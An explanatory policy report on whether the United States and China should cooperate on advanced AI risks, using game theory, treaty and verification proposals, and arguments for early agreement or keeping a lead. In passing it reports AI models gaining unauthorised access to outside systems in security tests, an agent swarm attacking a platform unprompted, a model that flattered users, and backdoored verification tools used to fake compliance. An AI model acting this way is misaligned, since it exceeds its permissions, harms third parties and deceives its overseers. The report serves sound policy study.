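# Cooperation between states on the risks of advanced AI: economic competition and when to agree

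## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and they compete for the income and military power that more capable systems may bring. They also share the dangers, because the damage from an AI system that escaped its developers' control, or from a pathogen designed with AI's help, would cross borders. States could cooperate on these dangers in many ways, from an emergency phone line to a treaty that halts the most advanced AI work. The main obstacle is each government's fear that if it slows down, the other won't.

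That fear showed in public statements in September 2026. On the 12th, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed in public. A day later, President Trump told reporters in Ireland that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. The day after that, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman warned against "vicious competition", and an industry analyst told the state-linked Global Times that the United States would not hold back China's progress. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reports both remarks and notes that even Amodei wanted democracies to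 slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead over China.

Trump also said that the warnings were about things that "won't happen", so he is not a clear example of a leader who sees the danger and goes ahead anyway. But a leader who did see it might go ahead too. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) imagine a United States on the verge of building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, with human survival at stake. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which would end either in the same loss of control or in Chinese military dominance. Washington counts those outcomes as equally bad, so it builds because waiting seems riskier. Beijing can reason the same way about Washington, and then both build, though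 each would have preferred that neither did. Washington's decision depends on how likely it thinks China is to go ahead. If it put that chance at only 5%, waiting would seem less risky than building.

The calculation leaves out the economic stakes, which are the income, investment, jobs and national growth that depend on continuing to develop AI. These stakes mostly favour building. In September 2025 the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The next month a public statement called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, responded by citing Alibaba's plans as a reason not to stop alone.

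### Why one state cannot remove the danger alone

Loss of control means that people can no longer constrain what an AI system does, even when it acts in ways nobody intended. Training rewards a system for doing what its trainers want, but many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training and different behaviour afterwards, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Systems have already overstepped their bounds in minor ways. According to Chen, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems on four occasions during security tests. These incidents were far from catastrophic, and researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Roussel and colleagues cite survey data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51%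 saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on the largest scale.

Roussel and colleagues call uncontrolled superintelligence a "public cost" because, whatever its probability, it threatens a rival state as much as the state that built it. A state that stops development therefore removes only its own contribution to the danger, and the least cautious developer still working may decide the outcome for everyone.

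A state that adopts safety rules alone can increase the risk to the world. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a pursuer six months behind, and tests domestic safety rules on the leader alone. Two of the rules lower the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the overall chance of one. Both slow the leader late in development, so the pursuer catches up when the systems are already very capable, and the model assumes that the pursuer learns about safety half as fast as the leader. The inputs come from a scenario in which full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, so the direction of this result matters more than its size.

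Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, worry that people will deliberately misuse AI for chemical weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Someone in one country can use an AI product made in another to do harm in a third, so a country with strict rules is still exposed to products from countries without them. Preventing misuse also gets harder over time. The paper cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, so a system that only a few giant companies can afford today comes within reach of many more groups later.

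Another risk is war between the rivals themselves. AI is harder to count than missiles, so two governments can look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win. Rendall and colleagues also point to the fear of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on all others. A government that expects its rival to gain one has a motive to strike first. Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that it would. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to picture either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research. Katzke and Futerman are more pessimistic. They argue that China could erase the American lead by stealing the work, and that security tight enough to prevent the theft would give China a reason to use force.

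### The basic terms

In this report, *advanced AI* means AI at or beyond the level of human experts across most intellectual work, including systems well above that level, such as superintelligence. Ho and colleagues use the term for any highly capable, general-purpose system, while other writers call AI at roughly the expert level "artificial general intelligence". In September 2026, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" for the technology as a whole, according to the White House statement quoted in the CBS News article *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. An official meeting on "super intelligence" may therefore well be about ordinary AI.

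The *frontier* is the most capable AI at a given time, together with the work that advances it. *Compute* is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI, and also the amount of calculation these perform. Gan divides a laboratory's compute between serving customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. Under an agreement, a country could stop research on stronger models and keep selling the AI it already has. But because all three activities use the same chips, an inspector who counts chips would still need to find out what they are used for.

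The *leader* is the state with the most capable AI, and the *follower* is the rival behind it. States can swap these roles, but in most of the literature the United States is the leader and China is the follower. A *race* is a contest in which each side speeds up, and accepts more danger, because it expects the other to do so. Two countries can both have large AI industries without being in a race, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence.

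### Four letters for four outcomes

Suppose two states can each either wait, which means holding back at the frontier of AI, or advance. Their choices produce four possible outcomes, and a letter can stand for the value of each outcome to one of the states.

| | The rival waits | The rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **The state waits** | C: joint restraint | S: waiting while the other advances |
| **The state advances** | T: advancing while the other waits | R: a race |

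Gan puts numbers to these. Survival is worth 1 to each state, and strategic control is worth another 4. The two states split that control evenly unless one advances alone and takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both wait, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. A state's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the value of what the state would then have, minus 0.8 if it advances or 0.2 if it waits. The middle column below shows these payoffs. The right-hand column departs from Gan in one number, raising the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 40% when one state advances alone.

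| | Lone advance carries a 20% risk | Lone advance carries a 40% risk |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| **T** | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 | 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.2 |
| **R** | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **S** | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.6 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.4 |

In the middle column, if the rival waits, the state gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by waiting. If the rival advances, the state gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by waiting. The state therefore does better by advancing, whatever it expects the rival to do. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both advance and get 1.0 each, although they would each have got 2.5 if both had waited. Any game whose payoffs rank T, C, R, S from best to worst is a *prisoner's dilemma*.

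In the right-hand column the order is C, T, R, S. A state now does better to wait if its rival waits (2.5 against 2.2), but still does better to advance if its rival advances (1.0 against 0.4). This is a *trust dilemma*, or stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, joint restraint and a race, and which one the states reach depends on what each believes about the other. With these inputs, the switch from one game to the other comes when the risk of a lone advance passes 34%. Nobody knows the actual risk, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control either.

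The amount of trust a trust dilemma demands depends on the payoffs. With the right-hand numbers, a state should wait only if it thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to wait too. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the same game with more lopsided payoffs of 10 for C, 2 for T, 1 for R and 0 for S. (Their printed table swaps T and S, but the text makes the intended order clear.) With those payoffs, the rival only needs to be more than one-ninth likely to wait. So two people can agree that the rivals face a trust dilemma and still disagree about whether restraint is realistic.

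In the 1970s the political scientist Robert Jervis used both games to analyse the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make other states less safe and provoke them to respond (*The Tragedy of Productivity*, 2025). Which game fits the United States and China is still in dispute.

### From a hotline to a treaty

An *arrangement* is any agreed mechanism between states, and the lightest ones only keep states talking. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is one of these. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was to meet by November. A hotline or a dialogue can stop an accident from turning into a war, but it doesn't commit any state to slowing down or change what a state gains by advancing alone.

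Ho and colleagues describe shared institutions that would take cooperation further. A commission of experts could give governments an agreed account of the risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. A joint project could pool safety research, on the model of the physics laboratory CERN. An organisation closer to the International Atomic Energy Agency could set safety standards and perhaps monitor whether countries follow them. Monitoring is a much bigger step than the others because it requires *verification*, the means by which each party checks that the others keep an agreement. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be highly difficult.

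The most far-reaching agreements are treaties that limit frontier AI itself. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes one that would end after five years. In that time its members would set up a body to judge whether the world is prepared for rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society, and so whether the limits can loosen. Members could withdraw, a right included mostly in case a country outside the treaty could build frontier AI. Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has a longer timetable. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 once AI matches the top human experts, and start again in 2040. During the pause each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips, and training runs take place only in audited data centres. These checks are meant to catch a *breakout*,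 a secret or sudden advance by a party that has agreed to hold back, while the other side still has time to respond.

How far along this range states need to go depends on the game. In a trust dilemma, a public promise helps a little because a government that breaks it loses credibility. Katzke and Futerman count such a promise as a weak form of commitment. In a prisoner's dilemma, a bare promise leaves T above C, so the parties also need a way to detect cheating and make it not worthwhile.

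There are three main views on what states should do. The first is to agree early, before the systems become more dangerous and states become less willing to compromise. The second is to stay ahead, so that the more trusted state reaches advanced AI first and can spend part of its lead on safety or bargain from strength. The third is to rely on deterrence, the threat of retaliation or sabotage against a state that pushes too far, and to leave a treaty until later, if ever. People who hold these views disagree about which game-theory model fits the rivalry, whether a deal is easier to strike while nobody knows who will lead, whether growing profits will make restraint too expensive, and how much the history of arms control applies to software. Those who want a pause also have to say how long it could last before a state was able to break out of it too fast for others to respond, and what a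 treaty would have to limit, inspect and offer in return.

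## The case for agreeing early

Nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive, how fast it will improve after that, or how hard it will be to control. People who want states to agree early argue that governments can act without these answers, because coordination between rivals would help in most of the possible outcomes. Coordination also takes years to build, so a government that waits for certainty will probably have no arrangements in place when it needs to deal with its rival quickly.

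*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, argues that some investments are worth making whether AI transforms the world in 2030 or in 2050, including forums for international coordination and technical expertise inside government. Other policies, such as aggressive near-term safety rules, make sense only if the technology is close. The usual reason for preparing early is that a government that prepares too late could face dangerous systems without safeguards, while one that prepares too early has only paid for expertise and institutions before it needed them.

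Sarma and colleagues accept that comparison only up to a point. Early rules can favour large firms over start-ups and discourage research, and nobody will be able to count the studies that were never done. An advocate could also use the same comparison to justify almost any precaution. The argument is therefore strongest for measures that impose little burden and that governments can reverse, and it weakens as the proposed agreement becomes more demanding.

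### How the argument developed

An early version of this case was a response to writers who held that attempts to slow AI would fail because countries compete with one another, and who pointed to failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) examined how AI differs from the nuclear case. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) concluded that states have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but that AI is harder to control.

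Part of the gain comes from how much a small lead might be worth. Shulman and Armstrong had in mind an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems take over AI research and design ever better successors. A rival a few months behind could then be many generations of technology behind, perhaps so far that the leader could safely disarm it even if it had nuclear weapons. The other part comes from the danger of development itself. Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations suggested this was extremely unlikely. The nuclear record is therefore a poor guide to whether leaders would delay a decisive weapon to avoid a serious chance of catastrophe.

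AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons because AI research, as the pair saw it in 2011, needs only skilled people and computers, whereas a bomb needs rare materials and large specialised equipment. Other states can also punish a state that cheats on a nuclear agreement, but one that secretly achieved an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore them. Cheating has become a little easier to detect since 2011, because frontier developers now build gigawatt-scale data centres, as Lennart Finke describes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, but the problem of punishing it remains.

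In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), Brian Tomasik predicted that governments would probably end up controlling AI development and that hostile governments would skimp on safety. He thought they were more likely to cooperate if they considered the problem decades ahead, because a country loses little ground by negotiating while the technology is far off and most research is public. A government that noticed the problem late might panic and build up its own defences.

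Nick Bostrom discussed collaboration in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, he expected that averting a race would bring more safety work, slower progress, less damage from conflict, more exchange of ideas about safety and a fairer division of the results. He also thought compromise might be easier than it looks. Most people's wants level off as they get richer, so a share of an enormous gain is worth nearly as much to them as the whole, though this may stop being true if wealth can buy extra years of life. Bostrom saw an advantage in starting before anyone knows who will benefit most, and Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) likewise argues that some deals depend on shared uncertainty. Starting early is difficult because few people yet think the project is important.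 Bostrom proposed beginning with the principle that anyone who develops superintelligence should do so only for the benefit of all humanity. Governments could sign this without giving anything up, but for the same reason it would not restrain them.

Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) proposed six conditions that favour cooperation and judged how well AI met them.

| Cooperation is more likely when | Dafoe's view of AI in 2018 |
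|---|---|
| Both parties see a strong interest in agreeing | Possibly good, if both come to fear for human survival and see large gains from cooperating |
| They otherwise trust each other | Fairly good, compared with the rivals in other arms races |
| They agree on what compliance consists of | Poor |
| They can check compliance easily, publicly and quickly | Poor, but technical work might help |
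| Cheating by one does the other little harm, for instance because a breakout takes a long time | Poor, but technical work might help |
| They have little other temptation to cheat | Poor |

The judgement on trust is out of date. Dafoe called relations between China and the West relatively cooperative, but the United States has since restricted China's access to advanced chips to protect its lead. But people can work on some of the things that scored poorly. Engineers can devise ways to check compliance, and negotiators can agree on what would violate a ban years before anyone has to decide whether to impose one.

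The strongest case for agreeing early is that states should start now on whatever would make a promise of restraint credible later, even if they don't make that promise yet. Dafoe made a similar argument about institutions. He thought an international agency that only sets safety standards was feasible and "almost certainly worth pursuing", because without shared standards nobody knows what compliance means. He left open whether great powers would ever accept an agency that rules on violations, enforces the rules itself, or holds a monopoly on the most dangerous AI.

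### Testing the argument against different futures

Forecasters disagree about timing by decades. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Earlier that year the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) when AI would outperform strong professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). Assuming this happens within the century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The two questions differ, and Sarma and colleagues report that wording alone can shift answers by ten to fifteen years. They also find that people with similar training, looking at the same data in the same organisation, often reach very different conclusions.

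If advanced AI is two years away, states don't have time to negotiate a treaty and train its inspectors. They would have to coordinate through whatever already exists, such as officials who know each other and a staffed phone line. Sarma and colleagues concede that on the shortest forecasts many of the preparations they propose would come too late, and they conclude that governments should begin at once with what they can do quickly. If advanced AI is 25 years away, states have plenty of time to negotiate, and the main danger is premature rules. A limit designed for today's models might not fit the systems that eventually matter, in which case states would have given up years of benefits for little safety.

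A treaty that stays dormant until it is needed might avoid both problems. A 2025 opinion article in the South China Morning Post urged Xi and Trump to sign one that would restrict AI only if models came close to posing a global threat, as judged by a network of national safety institutes, including China's. But the institutes would have to decide when that point had come, and Sarma and colleagues are wary of relying on such thresholds. AI has already passed several that once would have seemed remarkable, and none of them changed policy dramatically on its own. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, and people dispute their meaning when a system crosses them.

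Sudden progress makes coordination more valuable but also more dangerous to rely on. An intelligence explosion would leave no time to negotiate, so states would have to agree on any rules beforehand. But a state that secretly broke those rules could become too strong to punish, and the states that had complied would be unable to resist it. Incident reports might also give little warning, because there could be few incidents before the jump. If progress is gradual, rivals can watch failures accumulate and revise their rules several times. The case for some of the more drastic schemes is also weaker. Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, doubts that a highly secretive international project makes sense if AI advances by many small steps.

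The value of an agreement also depends heavily on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. If safety is easy, a race does less damage and a pause mostly delays the benefits. Those benefits could be very large. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) note in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that the speed of progress might decide whether people alive today survive to enjoy much longer lives. Coordination helps most if safety is hard but solvable, because it gives developers more time to solve it. Shulman and Armstrong thought that with abundant time and careful, centralised work, developers could very probably avoid the dangers. If no amount of work would make the most capable systems safe, a temporary agreement only postpones the problem, and some people propose never building them.

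Even in a race, states have some reason to be careful, because winning is worthless if the winner then destroys the world. Suppose a state that rushes has a 50% chance of winning and a 60% chance of controlling what it builds. Its chance of a good result is then 30%. Taking more care would raise its chance of control to 90% but slow it down. If its chance of winning falls to 40%, its chance of a good result rises to 36%, so it will be careful without any treaty. If its chance of winning falls to 30%, its chance of a good result drops to 27%, so it will rush. (This example counts a rival's victory as worthless. A state that could live with a careful rival winning has less reason to rush.) Coordination therefore helps most when safety measures slow developers down a lot. Brundage suspects that safety measures sometimes won't do so, because customers may prefer to buy from responsible companies.

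When two rivals are level, each fears that even a little caution will put it behind, and an agreement could relieve both of that fear. A state that is far ahead can be careful alone without losing its lead, and the follower may see any agreement as a way to keep it behind. Dafoe thought it plausible that a race grows more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks, but he also cited a model in which competition is fiercest when the competitors are far apart, and he left the question open. The question matters in practice because Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If close races are the dangerous ones, any cooperation that helped China catch up would increase the risk.

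Openness can also backfire. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. They found that more teams and more hostility can raise the risk of disaster and, to their surprise, so can more information about each other's progress. A plausible reason is that a team which knows it is narrowly behind also knows how much caution it must drop to get ahead. This suggests that rivals should share what they learn from accidents but be careful about revealing exactly how advanced their best systems are.

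The last uncertainty is whether governments or companies will control advanced AI. Tomasik expected the American military to confiscate it from companies like Google at some point. That hasn't happened, and Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races at once, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. If companies lead, an agreement between governments will work only to the extent that each government can control its own firms. The firms can't replace such an agreement with their own, because the American executives who backed a slowdown in September can't commit a Chinese competitor to one. Government control would mean fewer parties to negotiate with, and Tomasik preferred a race between governments to a "Wild West" of a dozen private developers. But it would probably also bring more secrecy and more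 military motives, which make any agreement harder to verify.

### Modest steps and a binding halt

Contact between officials, incident reporting and joint research on verification are the best options across these cases. They are quick enough to be of some use if advanced AI is close, and they waste little if it is distant or easy to control. They also don't require either side to fall behind.

Cooperating on AI safety still carries risks, because it can help a rival. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examined four risks of joint work, which could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose secrets or give the rival a chance to do damage. They judged researching verification and writing shared protocols to be less risky than sharing infrastructure or testing models jointly.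 An inspector can confirm how much compute a training run used without learning how to build a better model, and a protocol mostly records what both sides already know. It could define an AI incident, for example, and specify who must report it to whom. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, by contrast, involves information that no government wants to show a rival.

Selective sharing of this kind has Cold War precedents. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, because both countries wanted fewer accidents and the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Verification research for AI would be more delicate. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner could hide a backdoor in a jointly built tool and later use it to fake compliance. They suggest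 developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

A binding halt does much worse in the same test. It would sacrifice benefits for decades if advanced AI is far off, and would do so needlessly if safety is easy. If progress is sudden and verification is poor, it could let a party that cheats win. Finke adds that a cap on training compute, the simplest kind of limit, wouldn't stop progress, because developers would keep improving their data and algorithms. He assumes that the parties would have no technical way to switch off each other's AI, in which case they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Governments may also change their minds about AI quickly, so he expects them to insist on a right to withdraw. He recommends four months' notice, which means a halt could end four months after one party lost faith in it.

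A halt looks far better if advanced AI is near, safety is hard and inspections work. Many serious people believe the first two, but their case for a halt then depends on those beliefs, which an argument from uncertainty can't justify.

Modest steps, by contrast, may achieve too little. They hold up in most of the cases partly because they require so little of states. If safety is hard and time is short, they could all work perfectly and still fail to prevent a disaster, so their value depends heavily on whether they lead to stronger measures. Dafoe observed that international cooperation often begins with norms, moves on to weak treaties between a few states and only later produces institutions. This pattern is encouraging, but AI may not leave enough time for the later stages.

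### Objections to cooperating early

Some critics worry that talking about an AI race will start one. When a friend raised this with Tomasik, he found some support for it in a story from the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might try to prevent advanced AI because of its risks. They agreed that it wouldn't, because holding back would make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. Tomasik replied to his friend that the idea was already in popular films, and that governments can't design verification for a technology they haven't been told about. Sarma and colleagues show that the worry has some basis, because forecasts attract money and talent, which helps bring about the predicted outcome. But Trump already talks openly about winning at AI, so silence can no longer prevent a race, though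 exaggerated claims about a rival's progress could still speed one up.

A subtler objection starts from Bostrom's argument that competing teams wouldn't share their insights about controlling AI. Tomasik pointed out that they wouldn't share insights about making it more capable either, so rivalry might slow progress as well as making it less safe. He couldn't tell which effect was larger. This is a good reason to hesitate over a joint international laboratory, where researchers would pool both kinds of knowledge. The objection applies less to incident reporting and verification research, because the parties can choose what to share. They can never fully separate safety knowledge from capability knowledge, though. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of training AI systems on human feedback, a safety technique that also improved the systems' performance.

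The most serious objection is that a global regime strong enough to control AI could abuse its power. Dafoe thought safety might require centralised control over AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects and the ability to shut them down. A government or faction that captured such a system would be very hard to remove. He suggested borrowing protections that countries use at home, such as divided powers and independent courts, but nobody has tried them on an institution like this.

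Refusing to cooperate doesn't remove the risk of tyranny. Shulman and Armstrong feared that a single country with a monopoly on an intelligence explosion could establish permanent totalitarian rule, and Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race itself would undermine liberal democracy. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the world can prepare for a catastrophic failure of coordination either by strengthening global governance step by step or by favouring a path that gives one actor a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to impose stability on everyone else if necessary. The less progress states make on global governance, the more tempting it will be to rely on a single power. So while the fear of tyranny is a strong argument against giving an international agency a monopoly on advanced AI, it is a weak argument against starting with shared standards and a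 way to report accidents.

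## The case for staying ahead

Many American officials and AI executives would rather trust the United States alone than an agreement between states. They think a lead held by a democracy is safer than a tie with China and far safer than falling behind it. A lead also allows time for caution, because a country that is a year ahead can spend part of that year testing its systems and still stay ahead. If it negotiates later, it can offer more and make stronger threats.

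People who reason this way disagree about speed. Some want to win outright. Others want to hurry because they think the period before advanced AI arrives is more dangerous than its arrival. A third group wants to slow down, but only as much as the lead allows.

### Winning outright

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for winning in June 2024. As Rendall and colleagues recount it, he wanted the United States to build superintelligence first because he feared that the technology could make totalitarian rule permanent. He also thought a large lead would help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, because the United States could "cash in" part of its lead to do extra alignment work during an intelligence explosion. He wanted an international agreement on a safety regime too, but after the United States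 had won and could use its strength to set the terms.

Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. The Trump administration took a broader view of winning in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). It wanted America to have the most powerful AI systems, American businesses to adopt AI faster, and American open models to become standards abroad. Its main method was to remove regulation. It asked agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding federal AI funds.

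Rendall and colleagues complain that the administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. Officials admitted in the plan that the inner workings of frontier systems are poorly understood, and they proposed research on interpreting and controlling them. But they justified this research by the need for predictable systems in defence and other work where lives are at stake. A research programme also doesn't slow developers down.

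This is awkward for Aschenbrenner's argument, which depends on the winner choosing to use its lead for safety. A government that had raced for years because it thought delay was dangerous would have to choose delay just when AI was improving fastest. Rendall and colleagues add that he seemed to assume China wouldn't attack first, and that the United States could then intimidate Beijing or disarm it with acceptable losses. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator at home, so victory wouldn't remove the danger of permanent tyranny that Aschenbrenner started from.

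### Hurrying through the dangerous period

The political scientist Sarah Kreps favors rapid progress for another reason. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, she argues that the most dangerous period is before advanced AI arrives, when each government knows the technology is coming but can't tell how far its rival has got. That uncertainty worsens the security dilemma, and some governments may decide to strike before they fall behind. Kreps compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Rapid progress would shorten the period of uncertainty. Once it arrives, advanced AI could also reduce misunderstanding, for example by helping leaders forecast how a crisis over sanctions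 or a blockade might escalate.

Her argument supports speed more than it supports an American lead. She wants governments to treat advanced AI as shared infrastructure, and she assumes that they can follow one another's progress from published test results and the size of training runs. She admits that this openness is a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides may lose ground. She answers that states could learn a good deal without intrusive inspections by tracking compute and energy use, and that they could open up in small steps.

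But if such tracking works well enough to make a fast race transparent, it should make slower development transparent too, which leaves less reason to hurry. The nuclear comparison also fits her conclusion badly. The crises she lists all came after the first atomic bomb, so its arrival didn't end the uncertainty. She also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is only a few years away, the period of uncertainty will be short whatever governments do.

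Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that speed itself is the danger. He expected computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, and he thought competition would push developers to cut corners along the way. Some companies had once held finished models back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically got between a few days and a few weeks. Better safety procedures could explain part of the change, but not all of it, because companies were still leaving too many known faults unfixed before release. OpenAI, for example, had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users too much. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also had policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did. A government programme might be more careful than a company, but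 a government that believed it was in a race would face the same temptation, and fewer outsiders would be able to see what it had skipped.

### Spending part of the lead

Dario Amodei wants to keep the lead but use some of it to slow down. In 2023 he had seen little point in a slowdown, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that two things had changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought that even an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reached critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

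He asked every frontier company to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so they could report incidents and check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did. He also asked companies in democracies to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because legal obstacles make it hard for competitors to coordinate. He also wanted democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

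In November he turned part of this plan into an outline of a federal law, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). As Parekh (2026) summarises it in *AI*, the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to:

- assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and disclose serious incidents;
- submit models to testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with the government able to block training and internal use as well as release;
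- admit the embedded evaluators;
- wait, for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones;
- hold back any model that passes certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

Individual states could pass stricter rules in most areas. Companies that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

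Amodei argues that democracies should slow down by no more than the length of their lead over China. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he says that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would run the alignment risks that American companies are working to prevent, and that even if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. In September he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In November he welcomed the new incident hotline with China and backed three bills to tighten chip controls, which Mowshowitz lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

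Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan alone. It postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January, and will wait longer if its safety work isn't ready, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. After training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model to improve later ones for the first 14 days. It is also moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work. Yet earlier in November a group found that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to the September plan, arguing that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questioned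 whether the industry should regulate itself. The November proposal partly meets that objection, because it would let the government block a model.

The harder problem is that the lead is too short to provide the extra year or two Amodei hoped for. Parekh reports that he puts it at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If the lead is nine months and American companies take 18 months longer than they otherwise would, Chinese developers would catch up halfway through that delay unless something slowed them as well. A single company can't rely on the national lead to slow down alone either, because American companies are only a few months apart and it would mostly lose ground to the others.

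Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he estimates that a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone fully automated AI research by about two months. Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since its other research continues in the meantime.

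### What chip controls add

If China also needs to slow down but won't agree to, export controls are the obvious tool. Developers need huge numbers of advanced chips to train frontier models, and American companies design the best ones. Washington can withhold these chips to slow Chinese developers without slowing American ones. It has restricted sales to China of chipmaking equipment since 2019 and of advanced AI chips since 2022. Anthropic has argued that the first nation to develop powerful AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that controls have the most effect now, while Chinese chips are harder to produce and use more power. In two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic also urges Washington to stop Chinese companies from "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the outputs of better ones.

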